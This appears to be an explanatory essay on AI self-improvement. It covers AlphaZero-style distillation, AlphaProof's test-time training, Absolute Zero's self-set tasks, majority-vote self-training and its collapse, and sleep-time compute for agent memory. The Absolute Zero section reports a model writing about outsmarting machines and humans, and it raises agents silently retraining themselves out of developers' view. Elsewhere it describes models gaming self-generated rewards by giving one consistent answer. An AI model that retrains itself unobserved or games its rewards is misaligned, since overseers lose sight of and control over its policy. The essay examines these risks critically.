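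### Search, then distillation

Even with a game's exact rules, a program has to estimate the values of positions, because there are too many to store in a table. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives about 10⁴⁷ possible positions for chess and about 10⁷¹ for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. To improve, the program needs a way to produce better estimates than the ones it already has.

The predecessors of AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started by learning from thousands of games between humans. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero started from completely random play and went on to win 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated a human champion. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi the same year, under the name AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

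Both programs use a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a number that predicts the result of the game. Training repeats a loop.

1. The network suggests moves for the current position.
2. A tree search plays out hundreds of continuations inside the program, using the network to decide which lines to follow and how good the positions at the end of them look.
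3. The program plays a move that the search favours, then does the same for the other side, until the rules say who has won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its immediate suggestions come closer to the results of the search, and its predictions come closer to the actual result.

The search then uses a better network, so its results improve again. At each point in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest sum of two terms. The first is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move so far. The second is a bonus that is larger if the network gave the move a high probability and shrinks as the search visits the move more often. The search therefore tries high-probability moves early, but keeps favouring them only if they lead to high values.

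For example, the network might give 70% to capturing a knight and 30% to a quiet king move. After a few dozen continuations, the search finds that the capture loses the queen, so its average value drops and the visits shift to the king move. After 800 continuations, the search has visited the capture 100 times and the king move 700 times. Training then moves the network towards 12.5% for the capture and 87.5% for the king move. The next time a similar position comes up, the network will favour the king move before any search. This process is distillation, and it makes a lasting change to the policy using a computation that the program would otherwise have discarded.

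Silver and colleagues express the whole adjustment as one quantity to minimise:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result v with the real result z, which is −1, 0 or 1. The second compares the network's move probabilities p with the search's visit shares π. The third discourages very large weights. The search corresponds to the improvement step in Howard's method, but the values it uses are estimates, so the theorem does not guarantee that each round will help. AlphaGo Zero therefore tested each new network against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won at least 55% of the games. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated a single network continually.

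The AlphaGo Zero paper in *Nature* reports Elo ratings for the program with and without search. On this scale, a 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about ten games for every one it loses. The full program is rated 5,185. The same network without search, playing whatever move it rates most probable, is rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which used search to beat the European champion in 2015. Distillation had therefore given the network a professional's strength without search, but 2,130 points of the full program's rating still depended on search during play.

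AlphaZero's main results are match results. It played 100 games against each opponent, with a minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, a leading chess program | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, a leading shogi program | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero made up for searching nearly a thousand times fewer positions by better choosing which to examine. Chess programmers objected that the fixed minute per move and a small memory allowance handicapped Stockfish. AlphaZero also won a longer match under more usual conditions, reported in *Science* in 2018, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws.

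All of this improvement took place in training. AlphaZero's developers used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the networks, then stopped training and entered the finished network in the matches. During a match, the program searched before every move, but this was reasoning within one answer and did not change the network's weights.

A small change would turn the same loop into an update between inputs. A commercial chess program could play itself on the owner's computer each night and keep the new weights, so it would play differently against the owner each morning.

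### The same loop with a proof checker

In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the rules of a game, although there is no opponent or fixed starting position. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. A position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a short command that carries the proof forward one step. The system loses one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the system has to prove all of them, and the value of the position is that of the hardest part.

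Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof learned from human work before it began practising. Its network was trained first on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. To supply practice problems, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, often translating the same problem in several ways. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, its first attempt was correct 60% of the time. The errors did little harm to training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the program can try to prove or disprove. However, Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and cannot check whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

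During the main training, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and its network learned only from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. As in Go, the network learned much of what search had previously had to find. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions of the network could not match that even with vastly more search.

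This training also took place before release, but AlphaProof has a second stage that is much closer to updating between inputs. When ordinary search fails to solve a problem, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trains a copy of its network on these variants and the original problem, using Lean to check every attempt. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists an extension of another system, Kimina-Prover, that uses the same idea.

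The second stage raised AlphaProof's scores on two sets of problems it had not trained on. One has 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and the other has 189 problems from the Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The budgets measure time on one TPU, Google's specialised AI chip.

| Method | Average budget per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
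|---|---|---|---|
| Search, weights fixed | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, weights fixed | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues conclude that training on variants often solves problems that more search alone would not. They may be right, but these scores don't separate the effect of training from the effect of using more compute. Going from two minutes to 12 hours of search multiplied the compute by 360 and added 10.5 points on the Olympiad set, or about four points for each tenfold increase. Going from 12 hours of search to 500 days of training on variants multiplied it by 1,000 and added 14.6 points, or about five for each tenfold increase. If search had kept improving scores at its earlier rate, it would have achieved most of the same gain without changing any weights.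 It probably would not have, because search usually has diminishing returns, but only a comparison with equal compute could show how much the changed weights contributed.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after two to three days of this training on each. A separate program solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model supplied 500 guesses. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong guesses for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth, which was the hardest. It later proved the correct answer to all three.

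Whether the second stage counts as a between-input update depends on what happens to the specialised copy of the network. If the operators delete it once the proof is complete, the training was a compute-intensive way of reasoning about one question. If the copy goes on to handle the next problem, the policy has changed permanently, and all of the change came after the last input. The variants come from Gemini, a separate language model, so they are internal only if Gemini counts as part of the agent. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, use a looser definition. They call a process self-improvement if it runs repeatedly without human supervision, and they explicitly allow outside teachers and verifiers. Under that definition, a model could count as improving itself even if it used information from outside itself.

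AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, has been used on research problems rather than competition problems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reported in May 2026 that it had solved 9 of the 353 open problems it tried from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The computation cost a few hundred dollars per problem. A computer verified every proof, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

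A proof of an open conjecture shows that computation and a reliable checker can produce something no human knew, but not that the system's policy changed along the way. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* describes several recent systems that let a general language model write proofs, read Lean's error messages and try again, without further training. One of them, Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Seed-Prover 1.5, whose developers trained it to use such tools, solved 11. An agent without this training starts each problem with the same policy unless it saves its proofs or notes where it will read them again.

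### A model that sets its own exercises

In all these cases, someone else supplied the game or the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model invents its own small programming tasks and then tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks its work.

Each task consists of a program, an input and the output the program produces from it. The model sees part of this and has to supply the rest. For example, the program might sort a list of numbers and return the second. In a deduction task, the model sees the program and the list 4, 1, 3 and has to predict the output, which is 3. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. Any such input is accepted, so the interpreter runs the program on the model's answer instead of comparing the answer with the original input. In an induction task,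 the model sees a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write the program. The interpreter tests the program on pairs the model has not seen, so a program that only memorises the examples fails.

The interpreter also screens the tasks. It rejects programs that crash, and it runs each program twice to check that the output is the same both times. A filter excludes programs that use certain sensitive packages, such as ones that can delete files. The first task the model saw was a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues write that the model could have started without it.

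Inventing tasks would be useless if the model kept setting itself exercises that were trivial or impossible. The reward for the task-setting role deals with this. The model attempts each new task several times, and if r is the share of attempts that succeed, then:

reward for setting the task = 1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

When the model attempts each task eight times, it earns 0.875 for a task it solves once, 0.125 for one it solves seven times, and nothing for one it always or never solves. It therefore earns most for tasks it can solve but rarely does, and these tasks change as it learns. In the solving role, it earns 1 for a correct answer and is penalised for wrong answers and bad formatting. Training on both rewards updates the same weights.

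Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on standard coding and mathematics problems, none of which had been part of the training. The scores are averages in percent:

| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
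| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The gains in mathematics are striking because every exercise was about code. But some of them were measured on few problems. On one competition set of 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 6.7% to 20%, which means it solved six problems instead of two.

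Zhao and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter coding model beat the best comparable model trained on human-made problems by 1.8 points overall. But the two models had different starting points, so the gap doesn't measure the training method alone. The other model, which scored 48.6, started from the general version of Qwen2.5. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to that version, it scored about 46.8. On Llama, too, a method that used human-made problems did slightly better, scoring 20.5 against 19.2. In these tests, self-set problems worked about as well as human-made ones, but not clearly better.

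"Zero data" means only that the method added no human-made exercises. The starting models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code. Much of the ability that the new training brought out may already have been in the models in a form they could not readily use, like the short route in the robot's logs. Larger models gained more, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

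The experiments ran in a laboratory as ordinary training, but the method does not require this. A deployed agent with its own interpreter could set itself exercises and train on them whenever it was idle. If it kept the new weights, it would meet all the conditions for a between-input update, and its developers would have seen neither the new policy nor the exercises that produced it.

Zhao and colleagues warn, as a safety concern, that the Llama version occasionally produced worrying reasoning. In one example, which they call an "uh-oh moment", the model was inventing a task and wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Some readers have taken this as a sign that a model left to train itself develops hostile goals.

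A single sample can't support that. We would need to know how often such text appears among all the tasks the model wrote, and "occasionally" is too vague. Even if it had appeared in exactly one of a thousand tasks, a standard 95% interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. We would also need the rate for the same Llama model before this training, since its earlier training data included plenty of human writing about machines that outwit people. The model was also rewarded for writing tasks that a solver would usually fail, so a sentence about outsmarting the solver is a fair, if overblown, description of the job. The sample does show that checking answers reliably leaves the reasoning unsupervised. The interpreter checked whether the program ran and gave the same output twice, and the model's remarks about humans had no effect on either.

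### Where reliable judges run out

An agent can check its work against the rules of chess, Lean or Python millions of times a day at little cost, and its preferences don't affect the result. Byrnes argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that such checks exist only in narrow areas. Nobody has one for law, military strategy, moral philosophy or running a business. The warehouse robot is in between, because it can add up the minutes of a route perfectly but has no way to check whether the staff will mind a robot in the bay.

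Skills learned under a reliable judge might still carry over to areas without one. Byrnes thinks this has happened to some extent, since reasoning models trained on problems with known answers also got better at new scientific and technical problems. He also mentions reports that the same models became slightly worse at poetry, though he is unsure what to make of them. *Absolute Zero* provides further evidence of carry-over, but only from code to mathematics, where answers are also easy to check. Most of the work that people want language models to do has no reliable judge, so an agent improving between inputs needs another source of verdicts, and the most readily available one is the model itself.

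## Improving by a language model's own judgement

A language model can train on its own answers without anybody checking them. It answers the same question many times, scores the attempts itself, and trains on those with the highest scores. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes, so 64 attempts at one problem may produce a dozen different answers.

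Researchers mainly use three kinds of score. A majority vote gives one point to every attempt that ends in the most common answer and nothing to the rest. A confidence score is higher when the model gave high probability to the tokens it wrote. In self-grading, the model reads an attempt and scores it, for example from 1 to 10. Researchers then either train the model to imitate the highest-scoring attempts or use the scores as rewards.

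Without some kind of selection, this would achieve nothing on average. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) gives the short proof. If p(y) is the probability of output y, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise a quantity fastest, then the average push from training on the model's own outputs is:

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

When a language model trains on its own outputs, the updates cancel on average because the probabilities add up to 1. In experiments, however, models trained this way became more confident. The paper attributes most of this to training on the same outputs twice, and the rest to a common sampling setting that discards unlikely tokens.

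### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, ask how self-training can help when the data processing inequality rules out any new information. Their answer resembles the lock whose label implied its code: the model holds knowledge in a form that takes computation to use. They call the process sharpening. The trained model π̂ responds to a question x with roughly the response y that the original model would score highest:

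π̂(x) ≈ argmax r(y | x), taken over all responses y

Here r is the original model's own score for a response. The theorems mostly use the simplest such score, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole response.

A model may need training to give its own most probable response, because finding that response can be intractable even though computing the probability of any given response is easy. For example, say a model starts a solution with "Suppose" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. Ten equally likely continuations follow "Suppose", so each of those complete responses has a probability of 6%. After "Let", one continuation has a probability of 90%, which gives that complete response a probability of 36%. If the model always picks the most likely next word, it starts with "Suppose" and misses the response that is six times as probable.

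If the original model gives its top-scoring response once in 1,000 attempts, finding it by sampling takes about 1,000 attempts. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only samples responses and computes their probabilities must use more samples the rarer this response is, although methods that deliberately explore can sometimes do better. In their tests on seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 responses often beat choosing the most likely token at each step, and training on such picks preserved a benefit.

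One version of the training raises every response's probability to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two responses at 60% and 40% become 69% and 31% when α is 2, and 96% and 4% when α is 8. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to each final answer, then applies the same operation to the totals. As α grows, the model comes to give the majority answer every time, so majority voting is an extreme form of sharpening.

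Later work has made the condition for success exact. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that:

d(accuracy)/dα = Cov(correctness, r)

The right-hand side is the covariance between correctness and score. A little more sharpening on a question therefore helps if the model's correct responses score higher on average than its wrong ones, and hurts if they score lower.

### The generation–verification gap

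Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's judgement is worth before any training takes place. Let f be the model that answers and g the model that judges. Then:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u)]) − J(f)

J is the average quality of a set of answers, such as the share that are correct. The judge g gives each answer a score u, and w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The gap is J for the reweighted answers minus J for the original ones. In self-training, f and g are the same model.

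Suppose a model answers correctly half the time and, when judging its own answers, passes 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 40 correct and 20 wrong ones pass, so accuracy rises from 50% among all answers to 67% among those that pass, a gap of 17 points. If the model passed 80% of both, the gap would be zero.

To improve by its own judgement, a model only has to pass correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. It doesn't have to be better at judging than at generating, although people often say it does. Some models fail to meet even the weaker condition. In school and competition mathematics, Song and colleagues found no gain for the smallest models under nearly every scoring method. With some methods, the gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement rose steadily with the amount of computation used in a model's original training.

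The gap also depends on the kind of task. On trivia questions, it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, including one that answered 41% of them correctly. A model that never learned a date has little basis for recognising it. On small sudoku puzzles, which are easier to check than to solve, the largest Qwen-2 model could raise its accuracy from 9% to 26% by filtering its own answers. The smaller models gained nothing, apparently because they couldn't reason well enough even to check a grid.

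When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of judging and training, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. This makes sense if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer. In the example above, after one round the model gives only answers that it passes as judge, so judging again can't filter out the third that are still wrong.

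Some of the gain in accuracy came from formatting rather than judgement. Two of the models improved by more than the gap allowed because training had also taught them to write their answers in the format the test required.

### A majority vote on 100 questions

Suppose each of 100 questions has two possible answers. The model answers 70 of them correctly 60% of the time, and the other 30 correctly 40% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. It then trains on its majority answer to each question until it always gives that answer. It now always gets the 70 questions right and the other 30 wrong, so its accuracy rises to 70%.

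| Questions with a correct majority | Questions with a wrong majority | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 54% | 70% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 60 | 48% | 40% |

If s is the share of questions on which the majority answer is correct, training changes accuracy from 0.4 + 0.2s to s, so it helps only when s is above one half. Whether s is above one half cannot be determined from the model's own votes, because a 60–40 split looks the same whichever answer is correct.

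Later votes cannot correct the 30 errors, because the model no longer gives the correct answer to those questions and so a vote can't reward it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, the probability of the initially most likely answer goes to 1 under a majority reward, whether or not that answer is correct.

The table assumes that each vote picks the answer the model is most likely to give. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by that answer being wrong from errors caused by too few attempts. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a vote of five attempts picks the less common answer 32% of the time, and a vote of 65 attempts does so about 5% of the time. More attempts reduce the second kind of error, but when the model's most likely answer is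 wrong, they make the vote more likely to pick it.

An untrained model could also reach 70% by taking a vote on every question. Training makes the vote unnecessary, but the model then gains less from repeated attempts, a loss that *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) calls a sharpening tax. If someone could check the answers and allowed ten attempts at each question, the untrained model would find the correct answer to almost all 100, whereas after training it would find only 70, however often it tried. Song and colleagues saw a milder version of this, in which self-training made a model more likely to succeed within a few attempts but less likely to succeed within many.

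### Training on the exam questions

The best-known experiment with a majority reward is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. They gave models the questions of a test without the answers. For each question, a model made 64 attempts and took a vote, then trained on 32 of the attempts, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with the vote and 0 otherwise. They then tested it on the same questions. The scores are the average accuracy of a single attempt, in percent:

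| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 30 hard competition problems | 12.9 → 40.2 | 4.6 → 10.0 |
| AMC, easier competition problems | 35.6 → 68.1 | 23.3 → 32.3 |
| MATH-500, 500 competition problems | 46.7 → 83.4 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 29.1 → 27.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The Qwen model gained most in mathematics, its speciality, and lost slightly on the science questions. After training, its single attempts were more accurate on average than the untrained model's majority vote. In the two-answer example, training can at best match the accuracy of that vote.

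Zuo and colleagues point out that rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong. On the AIME problems, the vote initially found the correct answer only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers varied widely, so most of them differed from the voted answer and correctly received no reward. However, 92% is only modestly better than the result of never rewarding any attempt, which would have been right about 87% of the time because only about 13% of attempts were correct.

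Part of the gain may have come from learning to finish answers and state them clearly. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22% of the hardest, which suggests that something besides difficulty was lowering its score. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, close to the limit of 3,072, and 624 afterward. If many early attempts ran out of tokens or never stated a clear answer, rewarding agreement among the rest would also have rewarded finishing with a clear answer.

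The exam questions are inputs, even without answers. The model learns from them what kind of problem to expect and can vote on answers to them. Training on them overnight is an update between inputs only if all the questions have arrived beforehand and the model keeps the new weights.

A model can also invent its own questions, so that it needs no supplied ones. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods, including R-Zero. One part of R-Zero sets questions and another answers them. The only check on an answer is a majority vote among the solver's attempts, whereas Absolute Zero used a Python interpreter. To favour challenging questions, R-Zero rewards the question-setter most when the solver is about 50% confident. But a divided vote is weak evidence that the winning answer is correct, and the attempts may disagree because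 the question makes no sense.

### Collapse

Majority rewards can improve a model, but they can also ruin it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems without answers, using 16 problems per step and 32 attempts at each. On competition problems from outside those sets, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its starting accuracy. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak of an identical model trained with the correct answers.

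On the third and largest set, DAPO, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model's reward from its own votes shot up. The outputs had become near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Always giving the same answer maximises this reward because the model's votes then always agree.

He et al. compared many self-scoring methods, based on votes or confidence, and found that accuracy rose and then fell under all of them. When it fell depended mainly on the starting model, and changing the training settings only made the fall come earlier or later. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under prolonged training for every model it tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which avoided collapse in mathematics when scored by majority vote but still collapsed when scored by confidence.

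The damage depends on which score is used as the reward. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), confidence rewards end with nearly all the probability on a few tokens. Models that collapsed under a majority vote mostly kept their reasoning orderly but gave a wrong but consistent answer, and they did about as well as before on coding and general knowledge. A majority vote can also lead to near-random text, as Shafayat and colleagues saw.

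Training on a small set of questions is much less likely to cause collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on just the 30 AIME problems, it soon gave one answer to each, and accuracy levelled off without collapsing. Once all the attempts at a question agree, they earn the same reward, so the rewards no longer favour one attempt over another. The researchers found that small sets avoided collapse even when every initial majority answer was wrong.

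Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why the number of questions matters. The two-answer example treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. A change that makes "7" slightly more likely as the answer to one problem can make it slightly more likely for every other problem, and the votes then reinforce the shift. Ding found that, in a small language model, removing the direction of change that the questions shared prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

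### How wrong votes can still teach

Shared weights can also correct errors. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, with 256 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. One copy was rewarded for matching the correct answers and the other for matching the majority vote. They then tested both copies on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training problems.

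The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. About three of the other 68 changed from correct to wrong. At the same rates, the example with 70 correct majorities out of 100 would end with about 73, so training on many different questions can correct some of the 30 errors.

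Wilson and colleagues explain this by adding up the updates that each problem contributes to the shared weights. In a large batch, a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, and the rest comes from the other problems. Updates from wrong votes on different problems point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while updates from correct votes add up because those votes have something in common, such as sound algebra.

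Wrong rewards do far more harm when they share a bias than when the same number are scattered at random. In one experiment, some of the correct rewards were deliberately flipped. Flipping up to 30% at random left the average direction of training unchanged. If 20% of rewards are wrong at random, 80% of the push goes the right way and 20% goes the other way, which leaves 60% of the original push. But when 20% were instead flipped by a rule based on the length of the response, the alignment with correct training, which is 1 for a perfect match, fell to 0.29. At about 31% it became negative, so training was pushing away from correct answers.

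The experiment is limited because its full training runs were short and used only one model. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness. In the run with votes, the randomness of the outputs rose sharply after step 15, and the run ended too early to show whether a collapse would follow.

### What sets the ceiling

It follows from the theory that a correct answer must turn up among the attempts, or training cannot reward it, and that the model must score correct answers higher than wrong ones. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) supports this, finding that sharpening helps only where the original model already holds a useful signal. It also finds that simple selection without training gives much of the benefit.

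Training on many questions can raise the accuracy of the majority vote, so the original vote's accuracy is not a firm limit. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, self-training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts from 74.7% to 77.2% on MATH-500. Training with the correct answers as rewards raised it to 84.5%. The accuracy of single attempts rose by similar amounts, 24 points with self-training and 26 with correct answers. So self-training was nearly as effective at getting the model to give its most common answer on a single attempt, but it improved the accuracy of that answer only about a quarter as much.

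This suggests that a model's judgement can improve modestly without outside correction. The improvement comes from consistency across problems, as when a sound method learned on one problem changes the vote on another. Consistency can't be relied on to correct mistakes that recur across many problems, because the votes on all of them favour the same error. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect self-generated rewards to do worst on widely held misconceptions.

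One way to stop the judge from getting worse is to freeze it, though this also stops it from getting better. Shafayat and colleagues took all their votes from the original model and stored them before training began, which made training stable with about the same final accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that such stored votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but gave a much weaker push in the right direction. Shafayat and colleagues also tried stopping training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, which works well but requires someone to supply those answers.

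An agent can also use computation to help its judgement. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which the model checks its attempts with tools such as a program interpreter. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) notes that a verified answer can then outvote a more popular one. He et al. also report early evidence that rewards avoid the usual rise and fall when they are based on tasks that are easier to check than to solve.

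Such checks don't much help the warehouse robot decide whether the staff will mind it driving through the bay. If its language model wrongly predicts that they won't, a vote among 64 attempts will probably confirm the mistake, and training on the vote will increase the robot's confidence in it. The most direct correction would be a complaint from the staff, but a complaint is an input, so the robot can't receive one while it is improving between inputs.

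## Idle-time processing in language agents

A language agent can keep the results of its idle-time processing in notes instead of training on them. It then has to find and reread the right note each time, and the text takes up room in its context window. Knowledge in the weights is always in effect, but changing the weights usually means more training, with all the risks of self-training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already offers developers a service that reworks an agent's notes between sessions. The weight-based methods described below come from research papers.

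### Thinking before the question arrives

A language model often has a long document well before anyone asks about it. Most systems wait for a question before processing the document, then work through the same material again if a second question follows. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell et al., 2025) tested what happens if the model starts thinking about the document before the first question arrives.

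The ordinary procedure takes a question q and a context c, and spends a budget B of computation to reach an answer a:

T_B(q, c) → a

The new procedure has two stages:

S(c) → c′, and later T_b(q, c′) → a, with b much smaller than B

S is just a prompt instructing the model to draw inferences from the context and rewrite it in a form that might be useful later. Suppose the context describes a warehouse with 30 pallets, a fifth of them empty and the rest holding 40 boxes each. The model can work out in advance that there are 24 full pallets and 960 boxes. If someone then asks how many vans it would take to move the boxes at 120 per van, the model only has to divide 960 by 120.

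To test this, Lin and colleagues split existing mathematics problems into two parts, a context and a question. They gave 7,500 school-level word problems to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and 60 competition problems from the AIME to four reasoning models. On both sets, a model that had prepared using the context could match the accuracy of one that had not, with about a fifth of the computation after the question arrived.

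Additional preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and up to 18% on the competition problems, for a similar amount of later computation. On the school problems, the extra preparation consisted of several independent rewrites of the same context, joined together. Five rewrites generally worked better than ten.

Preparation did not always help. OpenAI's o1 gained little from it on the competition problems. On the school problems, models that could write at length after seeing the question did slightly better without it. Lin and colleagues suspect that the prepared text distracts the model with inferences irrelevant to the question.

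The fivefold saving also leaves out the tokens used in preparation. If an answer normally takes 1,000 tokens but only 200 after a 4,000-token preparation, the total for one question rises from 1,000 tokens to 4,200. The totals are equal at five questions, and at ten the prepared model uses 6,000 tokens instead of 10,000. Tokens may also be cheaper during idle time, because nobody is waiting for a quick reply. Lin and colleagues assumed that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting, and found that the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared a context.

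Preparation helps most when the model can guess what people will ask. Lin and colleagues had another model, Llama 2, read each context and compute how probable the actual question was. They then sorted the school problems into five groups by that probability and found that preparing gave a larger advantage when the questions were more predictable. But the predictable questions were also simpler, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of predictability from that of simplicity. I would still expect predictability to matter, because an agent with limited computation can't draw every conclusion in advance. For example, a robot that has spent the night planning routes to its 20 busiest stations gains nothing if the morning's orders all go to a new one.

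Sleep-time compute meets the three tests for a between-input update if the system keeps the rewritten context for later questions. The context arrived earlier, the next question hasn't arrived yet, and the model adds only its own inferences. In these experiments, preparing mainly helped the models answer faster. Given enough time after the question, they did about as well or slightly better without preparing, but under a tight time limit, preparing changes their answers.

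### How dreaming works

In May 2026, Anthropic launched a feature called dreaming in Claude Managed Agents, its service for developers who run agents. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's research, dreaming applies the idea of sleep-time compute to an agent's notes. During dreaming, the model checks and reorganises files. In *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, Thomas stresses that the name does not mean the model sleeps or has experiences like a person's.

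Anthropic set out the research behind the feature on 6 November, in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026). Combined with reports on the product, it gives the following sequence:

1. While Claude works, the system keeps a full log of the session. Claude also writes notes on whatever it expects to need again.
2. When the agent is idle, a dreaming job opens the notes and the old logs. In the product, a job can read up to 100 past sessions, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*.
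3. The model compares the notes with the logs, corrects mistakes, merges duplicates and removes entries that are out of date.
4. It looks for patterns across sessions, such as an error that keeps recurring, and fills gaps that the earlier sessions left. It can also build a wiki, a set of pages that refer to one another.
5. It promotes the most valuable notes to a short text that the system loads at the start of the next session. The rest stay in files that the agent can search.

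*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) explains that the short text has to stay short because it uses up tokens in every session, and too much of it makes the model worse at following instructions. So the model has to keep pruning what it has promoted into that text.

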